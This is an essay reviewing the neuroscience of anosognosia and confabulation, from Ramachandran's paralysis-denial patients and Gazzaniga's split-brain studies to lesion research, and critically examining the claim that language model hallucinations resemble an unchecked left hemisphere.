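# Anosognosia and left-hemisphere confabulation as an analogy for language model hallucination

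## Patients who deny their paralysis, and Ramachandran's explanation

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own disability after brain damage. Its best-known form follows a stroke in the right hemisphere, which controls the left side of the body. The patient's left arm and leg are paralyzed, but the patient maintains that nothing is wrong. *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes a 76-year-old Californian, Mrs. M., a few days after such a stroke. She knew that she was in hospital, that her daughter had brought her there and that it was Tuesday. The doctor questioning her was Vilayanur Ramachandran, a neuroscientist at the University of California at San Diego. She told him that she could use both hands, and when he asked her to point at a student with her right hand, she did. When he asked her to point with her left, the hand did not move. He asked why she had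 not pointed, and she answered, "Because I didn't want to."

Several writers have compared answers like hers with the false statements that AI language models produce in the same assured tone as true ones. A language model is a program that predicts text. It is trained on an enormous collection of passages to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next, then trained further to produce answers that human raters prefer or automatic checks score highly. The finished model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text. Next-word training favours true statements only to the extent that they are the more likely text. If a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, the likeliest-looking reply is a date, whether or not it is the right one. Such fluent, plausible and false statements are usually called hallucinations, though doctors use that word for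 a perception with no outside stimulus.

Confabulation is the medical term closer to the model's behaviour. It means producing a false account without intending to deceive and without recognising that the account is false. StatPearls' *Anosognosia* (2023), a clinical reference article, adds that confabulating patients mix real details with imagined ones. It also distinguishes anosognosia from denial in the everyday sense, where a person may admit to a disability but play down what it means and avoid treatment. The term anosognosia is still used loosely. Azouvi and Peskine, in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, apply it both to patients who deny a deficit and to patients who are unaware of it, and those may not be the same condition.

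A few minutes after the pointing test, Mrs. M. looked at the left hand lying in her lap and asked whose it was. She said it was certainly not hers but her son's, although her son was miles away. Clinicians call this disowning of a body part asomatognosia. It can accompany denial of paralysis but is a different symptom. William O. Douglas, the US Supreme Court justice, dismissed the paralysis that followed his 1974 stroke as a myth and told a visitor that he had been kicking 40-yard field goals with his left leg. He denied that the leg was paralysed but still assumed it was his.

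Patients who disown a limb can still reason logically about it. The Italian neuroscientist Edoardo Bisiach had a 74-year-old patient who insisted that his own left hand belonged to the examining doctor. The doctor clasped the patient's left hand between his own two hands and asked whether the patient had ever seen a man with three hands. The patient replied that a hand is the end of an arm, so a doctor with three arms must have three hands.

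According to StatPearls, 10% to 18% of stroke patients with weakness on one side have anosognosia, and Shreeve reports that it mostly fades within two weeks. This partly explains why the tests below involved so few people.

### The explanations Ramachandran rejected

Ramachandran objected to the idea that patients deny their paralysis to protect themselves from terrible news. A stroke in the left hemisphere can paralyse the right arm just as completely as a right-hemisphere stroke paralyses the left, yet patients with right-sided paralysis rarely deny it. If denial were a defence against the loss, it should depend on how severe the loss is, whichever side is paralysed. He still kept part of the Freudian vocabulary. He described the patients' excuses ("I have arthritis") as grossly exaggerated versions of the defence mechanisms that everybody uses, and he used the stroke to explain why they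 go unchecked.

The other standard explanation is that patients deny their paralysis because information about it doesn't reach them. Many people with damage to the right parietal lobe, an area towards the back of the brain, have unilateral neglect, so they eat from only the right half of the plate or shave only the right half of the face. They may overlook their paralysis in the same way. But a patient with neglect will usually acknowledge an object on the left once somebody points it out, whereas a patient who denies paralysis makes another excuse when somebody points out the motionless arm. Feeling in the arm is also not the only evidence of paralysis, since the patient can look at it.

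The patients may have known they were paralysed but been unwilling to say so. To test this, Ramachandran offered Mrs. M. and two other elderly patients a choice of tasks. They could win a small box of candy for a one-handed task, such as threading a large nut onto a fixed bolt or stacking blocks, or a much larger box for a two-handed task, such as tying a bow or cutting a circle out of paper. A patient who privately knew about the paralysis should have chosen the small prize, which they were certain to win. In 15 of 16 trials, the three patients chose the two-handed task. They fumbled with the laces or scissors, then fell silent or offered a reason ("I guess my arthritis is acting up"). They showed no surprise or frustration, and made the same choice on the next trial. Two comparison patients, who were also recently paralysed on the left and also showed neglect, immediately chose the one-handed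 task and wondered why anyone would offer them the other.

This is fairly good evidence, for such a small test, that the patients were sincere. The comparison patients had neglect without denial, so neglect alone cannot be enough to produce denial. The choices don't show why the three patients believed as they did, because a patient who received no information about the arm would reach for the large box, as would one who received the information but failed to act on it.

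Ramachandran suspected that patients who denied their paralysis still had information about it somewhere in the brain. One of them, a former journalist who had repeatedly failed to tie a shoelace, later told a student that she had tied it "with both hands". He observed that people who can use both hands do not normally mention it. Her remark is weak evidence by itself, but he had better evidence from Mrs. M. For a few hours after he poured cold water into her left ear, she admitted the paralysis and correctly said that it had lasted several days.

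### The hemisphere account

Ramachandran's explanation starts with healthy people. The senses deliver far more information than anyone can use, and some of it conflicts, but a person needs a reasonably consistent set of beliefs about what is happening in order to act. In *The evolutionary biology of self-deception, laughter, dreaming and depression*, Ramachandran (1996) proposed that the left hemisphere keeps these beliefs consistent by ignoring small discrepancies or explaining them away. Otherwise, people would rebuild their picture of the world at every stray signal and get little done.

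Some discrepancies are too large to explain away. On Ramachandran's account, the right hemisphere registers the conflict between the story and the incoming evidence. Once the conflict passes a threshold, the right hemisphere forces what he called a "paradigm shift", in which the brain discards the old model and builds a new one from the same data. Shreeve gives the example of a weekend tennis player with a sore ankle. A twinge does not fit with the sunshine and the memory of last week's game, so he tells himself that the ankle will loosen up. If the pain returns whenever he puts weight on the foot, he gives up the plan to play and goes home to rest.

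Suppose that a stroke damages the right hemisphere's part of this arrangement. The brain sends a command to the left arm, but the arm does not move. In a healthy brain, that conflict would be far over the threshold for revision. In the patient, nothing responds to the size of the conflict, so the left hemisphere makes up an excuse, as it would for a twinge. The excuses can become wildly implausible because even the worst ones don't trigger a revision.

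In his 1995 conversations with Shreeve, Ramachandran compared the left hemisphere to a general in a war room who has settled on a dawn attack when one last scout arrives with bad news. The general ignores the scout, or may even "tell him to lie in order to preserve troop morale". Popular retellings often call the left hemisphere a spin doctor instead. Ramachandran called the right hemisphere an "anomaly detector" in the same conversations and a "devil's advocate" in the 1996 paper, and he used the second phrase again in a later interview, You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript*. He also presented the idea to general readers in *Phantoms in the Brain* (1998), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee.

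Ramachandran was fairly careful in his claims. According to the 1996 paper, a failure of this process would "partially explain" anosognosia, and he told Shreeve that it would be unreasonable to look for such a complex function in one precise spot. When he extended his speculation to dreams and amnesia, he guessed that his colleagues would give it a 10% chance of being right, and he gave it 30% to 40% himself.

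### A false hand in a box

The test most directly relevant to the account used a wooden box with mirrors inside. Patients put a gloved hand in through the front and looked down through a hole in the top. They saw a hidden assistant's gloved hand, reflected so that it appeared to be their own. This let the experimenter make what they saw differ from what they were doing. One patient put her paralysed left hand into the box and tried to move it in time with a metronome while the assistant's hand went up and down. She denied seeing a hand at all. When pressed to say what was there, she reported a wedding cake, which is a hallucination in the medical sense.

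The result that people quote came from a second patient. With her left hand in the box and the false hand moving, she said that her hand was moving, as expected from someone who denied her paralysis. Ramachandran then had her put her good right hand in the box and move it while the assistant kept the false hand still. She said that she could see her hand moving.

This result is hard to explain by a problem with the left arm. Her right hand and the feeling in it were normal, so she had no disability there to hide from herself. She believed her hand was moving while she plainly saw a motionless hand, and she apparently didn't sense the conflict. Ramachandran concluded that she lacked the check itself, not merely some signal from the left side. But the result comes from one patient and has at least one other explanation. In the lecture notes *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, Mozer suggested that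 the right hemisphere keeps track of limbs on both sides of space. Damage to it would then impair her perception of either hand, which would explain the result without a general checker of beliefs.

A related study leaves the same question open. Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran asked three women in their late seventies, all paralysed on the left and all denying it, to watch another person who did not move his left arm when told to. Scientific American's *Mind Over Body* reported that one woman said of course he was paralysed, while the other two said without hesitation that he was moving the arm. The researchers guessed that the brain region holding a map of one's own body may also hold maps of other people's. This theory covers only bodies, so it is narrower than the idea of a devil's advocate for beliefs in general.

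How general the lost check is matters both for the theory and for applying it to a machine that can be wrong about any subject. As evidence of a general failure, Ramachandran pointed to right-hemisphere patients without anosognosia who are indifferent to news of a malignant tumour or a relative's accident. But the patients who denied their paralysis were sensible about other things. Mrs. M. knew the day of the week, and the three women in the later study could do simple arithmetic. One of the patients in the candy experiment scolded Ramachandran for offering sweets to a diabetic, so she recognised her diabetes while denying her paralysis. Losing the check on belief entirely should do more damage than this. Ramachandran planned to look for the check with brain scans, for instance by testing whether the right parietal area responds when healthy people glimpse a red ace of spades.

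He also reported, as a preliminary result, that one patient would admit her paralysis after he injected her left arm with salt water and told her it was an anaesthetic. The hemisphere account could explain this, since the injection gave her a story that easily accommodated a motionless arm. But the result would also fit the psychological explanation he had rejected, because a numbed arm is not very threatening.

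### The split-brain speaker

Michael Gazzaniga had come to a similar idea of a storytelling left hemisphere by studying epilepsy patients rather than stroke patients. Surgeons had cut their corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to stop severe seizures from spreading across the brain. Only about ten such patients have been tested thoroughly. After the operation, what a patient sees to the left of centre goes only to the right hemisphere, and what they see to the right goes to the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

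In the experiment that Gazzaniga recounts in Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*, a patient saw a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. He then looked at a row of pictures in full view and picked two that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, controlled by the hemisphere that had seen the snow, chose a shovel. When the experimenters asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". His speaking hemisphere had no access to the snow scene, but instead of saying "I don't know", he explained the shovel by linking it to the chicken. Gazzaniga called the left-hemisphere process that produces such explanations the interpreter.

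The left hemisphere's tendency to invent explanations also appears in other tasks. When experimenters flashed an instruction to laugh to one patient's right hemisphere, she laughed and said it was because the researchers were so funny. In a guessing game, a red light came on 75% of the time and a green one 25%, in random order. Always guessing red is right 75% of the time. People looking for a pattern tend to match the frequencies, guessing red on three turns out of four, which is right on average only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The left hemisphere looked for a pattern in this way, while the right settled on red. Later tests did not always show this division. With faces, which the right hemisphere specialises in, the right hemisphere matched the frequencies and the left answered at random. The tendency to look for patterns may belong to whichever hemisphere is good at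 the material.

Writers who compare split-brain patients with patients who deny their paralysis tend to overlook a difference between them. The split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere lacks information. It never received the snow scene, and the story about the chicken shed is a reasonable guess from what it did receive. Mrs. M. had the evidence, since she was looking straight at her arm when she said it was her son's. If Ramachandran is right, the stroke removed the process that would have used this evidence to overturn her belief. Somebody could correct the split-brain patient by mentioning the snow, but drawing Mrs. M.'s attention to her arm again achieves nothing. Similarly, a language model that gets a fact wrong because its training text never contained it differs from one that repeats the error even when its prompt contains the correct passage.

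That distinction depends on Ramachandran's account being right. Mozer's notes describe a rival proposal from 1993, in which the speaking left hemisphere of an anosognosic patient has lost access to the right hemisphere's sensations and memories of movement. That would make her a kind of split-brain patient after all. According to the notes, this leaves the confabulation unexplained, but missing information was enough to make Gazzaniga's patient invent a reason in the chicken shed case, which seems to meet the objection. Gazzaniga similarly suggests that patients who ignore the left side of the world are untroubled because nobody misses what they can no longer access.

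### McGilchrist's two kinds of attention

The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist has made the largest claims for the division between the hemispheres, first in *The Master and His Emissary* and later in *The Matter with Things*. He argues that both hemispheres take part in everything but attend to the world differently, and he rejects the old popular scheme of a logical left brain and an artistic right one. His example in McGilchrist (2026), *Boyle Lecture 2026—God, the Brain, and the Nature of Truth*, is a bird picking seed out of gravel, which needs narrow attention to get the seed and, at the same time, broad attention to notice the hawk. In his account, the left hemisphere supplies the narrow attention, which is used for grasping and using things and produces a simplified, fixed picture made of parts, like a map. The right hemisphere supplies the broad attention, which takes in wholes and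 context and stays alert to anything new.

Ramachandran thinks the right hemisphere intervenes when a story has gone too far wrong, while McGilchrist considers it the better guide to reality nearly all the time. McGilchrist's main medical evidence is his finding that, of about twenty-five of the strangest delusional syndromes known to neuropsychiatry, all but one arise always, or much more often, after damage to the right hemisphere. If the count is sound, it is striking, and it extends the pattern well beyond paralysed arms. But he chose the syndromes for their strangeness, and counting them does not show how often right-hemisphere damage leads to delusion. Most stroke patients with weakness on one side are well aware of it. McGilchrist also endorses describing the left hemisphere as itself deluded, which goes further than saying that delusions follow right-hemisphere damage.

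The writer Kenan Malik, whose first degree was in neurobiology, objected that McGilchrist had been selective with the data in *The Master and His Emissary*. He also objected that the book's larger argument, that the left hemisphere's outlook has come to dominate Western culture, did not need the neurology. Someone can urge people to think more in context without mentioning the brain, and knowing about the brain does not help to bring that about.

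In McGilchrist and Malik's *Split Brain, Split Views*, McGilchrist replied at length and with some heat that he had drawn on some 2,500 papers and had put the contrary findings in his notes. He argued that a few contrary studies do not refute a generalisation, just as Iceland is colder than Indonesia even though the coldest place in Indonesia has a lower average temperature than the warmest in Iceland. This is a fair reply to a critic who cites a single contrary result, but it gives an outsider no way to judge whether the 2,500 papers together support his claims. To the second objection, he replied that he was not proposing a one-way cause, since brain and culture shape each other. Malik pointed to a sentence in the book about a "power struggle" between the hemispheres that "explains many aspects of contemporary Western culture", which is hard to read as anything but a causal claim.

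Malik's sharpest objection was to McGilchrist's statement that the left hemisphere is not aware of its own limitations. Malik replied that a hemisphere is not aware of anything: "It is only the person who is aware." McGilchrist granted in a follow-up that, taken literally, a person's mind believes and decides, not half a brain. The same objection applies to Ramachandran's general and devil's advocate, but his account can be stated without them. One process maintains the current belief, another measures how badly the evidence fits it, and the belief changes when the mismatch passes some threshold. It is much less clear what McGilchrist's claim would mean if a hemisphere cannot be aware of anything.

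## Controlled and lesion studies of the patients

If Ramachandran is right, a patient who has lost the right hemisphere's check should cling to wrong beliefs on any subject, even ones unrelated to the arm. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, tested this with a word game. Players received five clues to a target word, starting with a vague one and ending with one that gave the answer away. After each clue, they guessed the word and rated their confidence. The players were brain-damaged patients who denied their paralysis, brain-damaged patients who were aware of their deficits, and healthy people.

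In the riddle game, the patients who denied their paralysis were overconfident even when the clues were not enough to determine the answer. They often repeated a guess after a new clue contradicted it. Generally poor reasoning or memory did not explain these results. This is probably the best support for the hemisphere account from a controlled study, because the riddles did not involve the paralyzed arm and the patients had no need to protect themselves from the answers.

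However, all the patients solved the riddles after the last clue, so they could still drop a wrong belief when the evidence became conclusive. Ramachandran could reply that the stroke had raised the threshold for revising beliefs without making revision impossible. But a motionless arm in plain view is about as conclusive as a last clue, and the patients still deny the paralysis, so a raised threshold cannot be the whole explanation. Vocat and colleagues proposed that slow revision of beliefs contributes to denial when the patient has also lost movement, attention or the sense of where the limb is. The patients may also have noticed that later clues contradicted their first answer, but kept it because they were already nearly certain.

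The overconfidence, at least, also occurs in patients who are unaware of vision loss. Klingbeil, Mühlig and colleagues (2024), in *Undoubtedly unaware of homonymous hemianopia*, gave the same riddles to 29 patients who had lost half their field of vision after a stroke. Twelve were unaware of the loss, all with right-hemisphere damage. After the first two clues, the unaware patients were more confident than the aware patients and the healthy participants, although their memory and mental flexibility were no worse than those of the aware patients.

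### Reasoning with one hemisphere suppressed

In *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014), Marinsek, Gazzaniga and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and proposed, much as Ramachandran had, that the left hemisphere tends to form hypotheses and the right tends to reject those that conflict with other evidence. One of the studies they reviewed, by Marcel's group in 2004, compared patients with damage on either side. The patients rated how well they could do tasks that needed the paralysed limb, tried them, and rated themselves again. Only those with right-hemisphere damage still overestimated their ability after failing.

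Another experiment used electroconvulsive therapy, which can temporarily suppress one hemisphere. The researchers told patients that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, then asked whether Zambia has a flag. With the right hemisphere suppressed, one patient answered that it did. With the left suppressed, the same patient asked how anyone could know that about Zambia. In general, patients with a suppressed right hemisphere followed the logic even when it contradicted what they knew, and they answered faster and more confidently than before the treatment.

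Magnetic stimulation of the brain has given the opposite result. In two studies, stimulation meant to disrupt part of the right frontal lobe made people more likely to let their existing beliefs override logic, while stimulating the matching area on the left removed that bias. Marinsek and colleagues acknowledge this as the strongest evidence against their proposal. They suggest that the right hemisphere may also suppress irrelevant information, including prior beliefs. That would reconcile their proposal with these results, but if the right hemisphere both applies and suppresses prior knowledge, the proposal could explain almost any result.

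### Intending to move and failing to

A rival explanation places the fault in the control of movement. When the brain sends a command to a limb, it also uses a copy of the command to predict the sensations that the movement will produce. A comparison process then checks this prediction against the actual sensations. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou explain in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* that people's awareness of having moved comes mainly from the prediction. Healthy people notice a difference between the movement they intended and the one they made only when it exceeds a certain size. If a stroke paralyses the arm and also damages the comparison process, a patient who intends to move still predicts the movement and experiences making it, and no error signal corrects her.

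This account clearly resembles Ramachandran's, including the threshold, but its check covers only movement. In *Shared cortical anatomy for motor, awareness and motor control*, Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005) studied the lesions of right-hemisphere patients who stubbornly denied their paralysis. Denial was associated with damage to areas that prepare and execute movements, and to the area that receives sensation from the body. They suggested that the brain may monitor an activity with the same network that carries it out. The brain would then have many local checks instead of one devil's advocate, which would help explain why some patients deny that an arm is paralysed while admitting that a leg is.

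The explanation only works if the patients still intend to move. Recordings of muscle activity conflict on this, and each comes from a single patient. When Berti's group asked a patient who denied being paralysed to reach with the paralysed arm, a muscle on that side of the neck tensed as it would for a real reach. An earlier recording from another patient showed no such activity, though it is doubtful whether that patient was completely paralysed. Jenkinson's group tested planning in eight patients with denial, ten paralysed patients without it and 22 healthy people. Each person looked at a handle painted half pink and half yellow and said which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. Since the hands are mirror images, the good hand's grip showed the right answer for the paralysed one. Both groups of patients were right about 80% of the time, so the patients who denied their paralysis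 could plan a movement as well as those who admitted it.

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether intending to move a paralysed hand produces the false belief that it moved. They studied four patients with anosognosia and four without, all paralysed on the left, and placed a realistic rubber hand where each patient would take it for their own left hand. Patients either tried to move the hand, expected the experimenter to move it, or expected no movement, and were then asked whether it had moved. When the hand had stayed still, the patients with anosognosia were more likely to claim that it had moved if they had tried to move it themselves. If they had expected the experimenter to move it, they could see that it had not moved. The patients without anosognosia never claimed that a still hand had moved.

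This result is hard to explain by damage to a general anomaly detector. In both cases the patient expected the left hand to move and saw it lying still, so a broken detector should have missed the mismatch both times. Neglect of the left side should also have affected both cases. The experiment had only four patients, but it compared each patient's answers under different conditions, which the bedside tests mostly did not. It also suggests another explanation for Ramachandran's mirror box result. The woman was moving her good hand at the time, so her intention may have overridden what she saw.

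Movement control cannot be the whole explanation either. It accounts for a false belief at the moment of trying to move, but some patients fall when they try to get out of bed and still believe afterwards that they can walk. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou also describe patients who overrated their own ability to walk but answered more accurately when asked how well the examiner could walk in the same condition ("if I was in your present state"). Both questions require the same knowledge of the patient's legs. Asking whether an arm was ever "naughty" could also produce a different answer from asking whether it was weak.

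A later study of 26 right-hemisphere patients, *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, distinguished noticing a failed movement from revising one's beliefs about what one can do. Neglect did not impair the patients' ability to monitor individual errors, but it interfered with their ability to use those errors to update beliefs about what they could do. A patient might therefore notice that the arm did not move just now without concluding that it cannot move.

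The riddle and rubber-hand results are compatible if denial usually requires two faults, a false experience of moving and a reluctance to revise beliefs. This would also explain why patients abandon a wrong answer to a riddle after the last clue but still deny their paralysis when faced with clear evidence of it. Each time they try to lift the arm, they may feel again that they have lifted it, whereas nothing in the riddle game keeps prompting the wrong word.

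### Where the damage is, and how long denial lasts

The largest lesion study also points to a combination of faults. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) compared brain scans from 95 right-hemisphere stroke patients who denied their paralysis with scans from 79 who acknowledged theirs. They estimated from each scan which long-distance nerve tracts the stroke had cut, then looked for differences between the groups, allowing for age, lesion size, neglect, memory and severity of paralysis.

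Denial was associated with disconnection in three networks: one that prepares and monitors movements; the limbic network, which is involved in emotion, memory and thinking about oneself; and the ventral attention network, which picks out what is important. Damage to any one network did not explain denial on its own. The best statistical model combined the disconnections with direct damage to areas such as the insula, a fold of cortex that helps to represent the state of the body. Pacella and colleagues concluded that denial occurs only when poor monitoring of movement coincides with trouble noticing what matters and updating beliefs. That is plausible, but they inferred what each network does from other research, and their scans do not show that the damage stopped these patients from updating a belief.

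The time course is another constraint on any theory. In *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2010), which shares its title with Mozer's lecture notes, Vocat, Staub and colleagues followed 58 patients with left-sided weakness after a right-hemisphere stroke. They counted patients as anosognosic if they did not acknowledge the weakness even when asked directly about the limb. The proportion fell quickly:

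| Time after the stroke | Patients examined | Patients with anosognosia |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 50 | 32% |
| About 1 week | 44 | 18% |
| About 6 months | 19 | 5% |

Only 14 patients attended all three examinations, and the last figure is a single person. Still, denial was common at first and rare later. The first figure is well above the StatPearls estimate, probably because the researchers examined patients so early and included only right-hemisphere strokes. Tissue killed by a stroke does not grow back, so either another part of the brain takes over the anomaly detector's work within weeks, or the stroke only disabled the detector temporarily.

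At three days, the best predictor of denial was loss of the sense of where the limb was. By one week, neglect and disorientation predicted it better. To test whether poor self-assessment extended beyond movement, the researchers asked patients to estimate how many animals, or words beginning with M, they could name in a minute, and then had them try. Denial of paralysis was unrelated to the accuracy of these estimates or to scores on tests of frontal-lobe function. This fits poorly with the riddle results. The riddles are the more direct test because they track step by step how patients revise a belief, but a general failure of checking should have shown up in both.

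### Patients who cannot answer the questions

Neither of these lesion studies included anyone with left-hemisphere damage. The 2010 study left these patients out because many have aphasia, a loss of language, and might not have understood the tests. Researchers usually test for anosognosia with an interview, so they omit patients who cannot follow a question or produce an answer. This leaves out many people with large left-hemisphere lesions, which might well cause anosognosia, and makes the disorder look more confined to the right hemisphere than it is.

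*Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, by Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, describes a 2009 study in which Cocchini and colleagues tried two tests on 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage. They excluded 22 patients from the first test, a standard interview, and found anosognosia in 10% of the rest. In the second test, which required little speech, patients looked at drawings of actions and rated their ability by marking a scale. The researchers excluded only 12 patients from this test and found anosognosia in 40% of the remaining 30.

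The difference cannot all be due to aphasia. A rating scale may pick up mild overconfidence that an interview misses, so this 40% isn't fairly comparable with the 32% from interviews of right-hemisphere patients. A later study with the same drawings found anosognosia in only 18% of its left-hemisphere patients. Simioni and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found rates from 3.6% to 50%, and the highest figure came from just four patients with anosognosia. Lesion researchers have started to study both groups. *Neural Mechanisms of Anosognosia in Stroke Patients with Left- or Right-Hemisphere Damage* (Knaak, 2024) reports one such study from Vienna.

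Some of the left-hemisphere cases may be people whose brains are organised in the reverse of the usual way. One right-handed woman with severe denial after a left-hemisphere stroke had no language problems, and a scan showed that she used her right hemisphere for language. But this explanation does not work well for patients whose left-hemisphere damage caused aphasia, since their language was evidently in the left hemisphere.

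The Wada test gives a better comparison, because it can examine both hemispheres in the same person. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors inject a barbiturate into the artery supplying one hemisphere, which disables that hemisphere and weakens the opposite side of the body for a few minutes. In one study, all eight patients remembered the weakness after the left hemisphere had been suppressed, but none remembered it after the right had been. Later studies found much smaller differences. In one, 80% were unaware of the weakness after suppression of the right hemisphere and 59% after suppression of the left; in another, the rate was 66% for both. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, concludes from such tests that the right hemisphere's greater role is not merely a by-product of aphasia and neglect. That seems right, but with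 rates of 80% and 59%, unawareness is far from confined to one hemisphere. These rates also weaken Ramachandran's argument against psychological defence, which relied on patients with right-sided paralysis rarely denying it.

### Cold water and a video

Ramachandran observed that cold water in the left ear made Mrs. M. admit her paralysis, and other patients have responded similarly. The water stimulates the balance organs, and through them parts of the opposite side of the brain. Bisiach's group tried it on a woman who believed that her left arm was her mother's, and she recognised the arm as her own for up to two hours. Recognising the arm is different from being aware of paralysis, but other researchers have reported temporary recovery from denial of paralysis.

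The treatment also relieves neglect, and Berti's group suggests that it briefly revives the undamaged parts of the system that compares intended with actual movement. Its effects are therefore not specific evidence for a mechanism that checks beliefs. It can also work after left-hemisphere damage. Simioni and colleagues describe an ambidextrous patient, paralysed on the right after a left-hemisphere stroke, whose severe denial disappeared for two days after this kind of stimulation. The patient's language was only mildly impaired, so this may be another brain with functions divided unusually between the hemispheres.

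Watching a video replay can have a longer effect. In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that they had filmed a severely anosognosic woman from the waist up while they questioned her. When they asked her to reach for the examiner's hand with her left hand, she used her right. When she watched the replay, she became aware of her paralysis immediately and permanently. The only other change they observed was that her mood became much worse. She later said that during her denial she had kept hoping she could move.

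She had seen her arm many times before, but the video showed her from the outside, and she watched it when she was not trying to move. On the motor explanation, the second difference matters because she had no intention to move that could create an experience of movement. The researchers could not test the two differences separately because she had already recovered. Whichever was responsible, she revised a firmly held belief while her right hemisphere was still damaged, so the stroke cannot have completely removed her ability to do so.

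Emotion may also play a part in anosognosia. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, induced positive and negative emotions in 11 patients with anosognosia and compared them with ten controls. Negative emotion improved the patients' awareness, while positive emotion did not. Gainotti mentions another patient whose awareness improved with video feedback, but who found it so distressing that he tried to avoid further sessions. Gainotti takes such cases as support for the idea that patients deny their paralysis because they cannot tolerate the distress. They could equally show that it is distressing to learn one is paralysed, whatever had prevented the patient from knowing before.

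### Confabulation about the past

Patients with memory disorders confabulate too. A man in hospital may say he spent the morning at a job he left years ago, and get up to go to a meeting there. This kind of confabulation typically follows damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, or to the basal forebrain just behind it. A common cause is a burst aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, which joins the arteries of the two hemispheres at the midline. The damage can be on either side or both, so this is not specifically a right-hemisphere disorder.

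Confabulation and anosognosia may be functionally linked. People normally distinguish what happened from what they imagined or intended. This ability is called reality monitoring, and its failure could affect both memories and movements. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou cite early evidence that patients with anosognosia have trouble with it. But a sincere false story does not by itself indicate that the right hemisphere has stopped monitoring the left.

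Split-brain patients are the other difficulty for that account, because they don't generally become delusional even though their speaking hemisphere is cut off from the right. Marinsek and colleagues answer with Max Coltheart's theory that a delusion requires both an abnormal experience that needs explaining and a failure to reject bad explanations. Split-brain patients may lack the abnormal experience, and their left hemispheres may keep some ability to evaluate explanations. In this version, the right hemisphere does more of the belief revision than the left, but not all of it, and damage to it produces denial only in combination with some other loss. This version keeps Ramachandran's distinction between making up a story and checking it, and the riddle experiments give that distinction some support. Much less evidence supports a single anomaly detector in the right hemisphere that covers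 every subject.

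## The argument that language models resemble an unchecked left hemisphere

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, began with a complaint about a word. A hallucination is an experience, and a language model has no sensory experiences, so they proposed calling its false statements confabulations. They then argued that the new word also says something about how models go wrong. Their argument has roughly these steps:

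1. Language models confabulate.
2. In people, confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere.
3. After such damage the left hemisphere predominates, and it is literal, simplistic and too optimistic about itself.
4. A language model is therefore like a left hemisphere working without the right.
5. A person who reviews the model's output can supply what the right hemisphere would have supplied.

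They call this an instructive analogy and say they do not mean to treat models as people. Even as an analogy, the argument has some steps that are much better supported than others.

Models do confabulate, at least in the sense that they produce false accounts without intending to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that this happens because models choose their words partly at random. A user can often switch the randomness off, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. If the model's most likely answer to a question about someone's birthday is wrong, it will then give the same wrong date nearly every time.

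The link to the right hemisphere depends on treating two kinds of confabulation as one. Smith and colleagues define confabulation as the production of a false memory, and false memories typically follow damage at the front of the brain, on either side. They first list right-sided strokes as a cause alongside traumatic brain injury, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and dementia, but a few paragraphs later they mention only the right hemisphere. Some confabulation does follow damage there, and Bartolomeo (2017) reviews it separately from the memory kind. It mostly concerns the patient's own body and surroundings. Patients may disown their left limbs, hit them, feel a third left arm, or believe that they are in a different place. The evidence about the right hemisphere therefore comes largely from patients who are wrong about their limbs, not from the memory confabulation that suits the comparison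 with a language model.

Smith and colleagues cite only a chapter of McGilchrist's *The Matter with Things* for their account of what the left hemisphere does when it predominates. They don't cite Ramachandran, Gazzaniga, or any controlled study of patients who deny their paralysis. The claim about excessive optimism has some independent support, since the patients in the riddle experiments were overconfident. The rest depends on McGilchrist's reading of the literature, which Malik disputed.

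Even if all of that were right, it would not follow that a confabulating model is like a left hemisphere, because different faults can produce the same kind of false statement. Gazzaniga's split-brain patient invented a reason for choosing the shovel because his speaking hemisphere had never received the snow scene, whereas Ramachandran thought Mrs. M. had the evidence but had lost the process that would have used it. Smith and colleagues do not say which of these faults a model's resembles.

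Human review is a sensible precaution with or without the analogy. But a doctor who reads a model's summary can catch a wrong dose only if she knows or looks up the right one, and a check against a database could catch it too. Smith and colleagues also expect several specialised models to work together in a structure like the brain's, but by their own analogy each of those models would be a left hemisphere.

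### McGilchrist and his readers on AI

McGilchrist's claim about AI differs from the one that Smith and colleagues built on his work. In *Resist the Machine Apocalypse* (First Things, 2024), he wrote that AI "could in many ways be seen as replicating the functions of the left hemisphere". His reason was that both manipulate symbols that stand for experience without being in touch with experience itself, and that neither has any sense of the bigger picture. Earlier in the essay, he wrote that the left hemisphere without the right denies obvious facts and makes things up when it doesn't know what it is talking about. That passage is about brains, and he doesn't go on to say that AI makes things up. His worries about AI are mostly about lost work, surveillance and power.

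The Boyle Lecture also treats the two subjects separately. McGilchrist discusses delusions after right-hemisphere damage in one passage and compares the left hemisphere to AI in another. He says the left hemisphere's realm is rather like AI because it refers only to itself and cannot reach outside its own system to see its limitations. He adds that the left hemisphere, like AI, can see goodness, truth and beauty only from the outside, as things that might be useful. McGilchrist does not claim in either piece that AI confabulates as patients with right-hemisphere damage do, though a reader could combine these passages into that claim.

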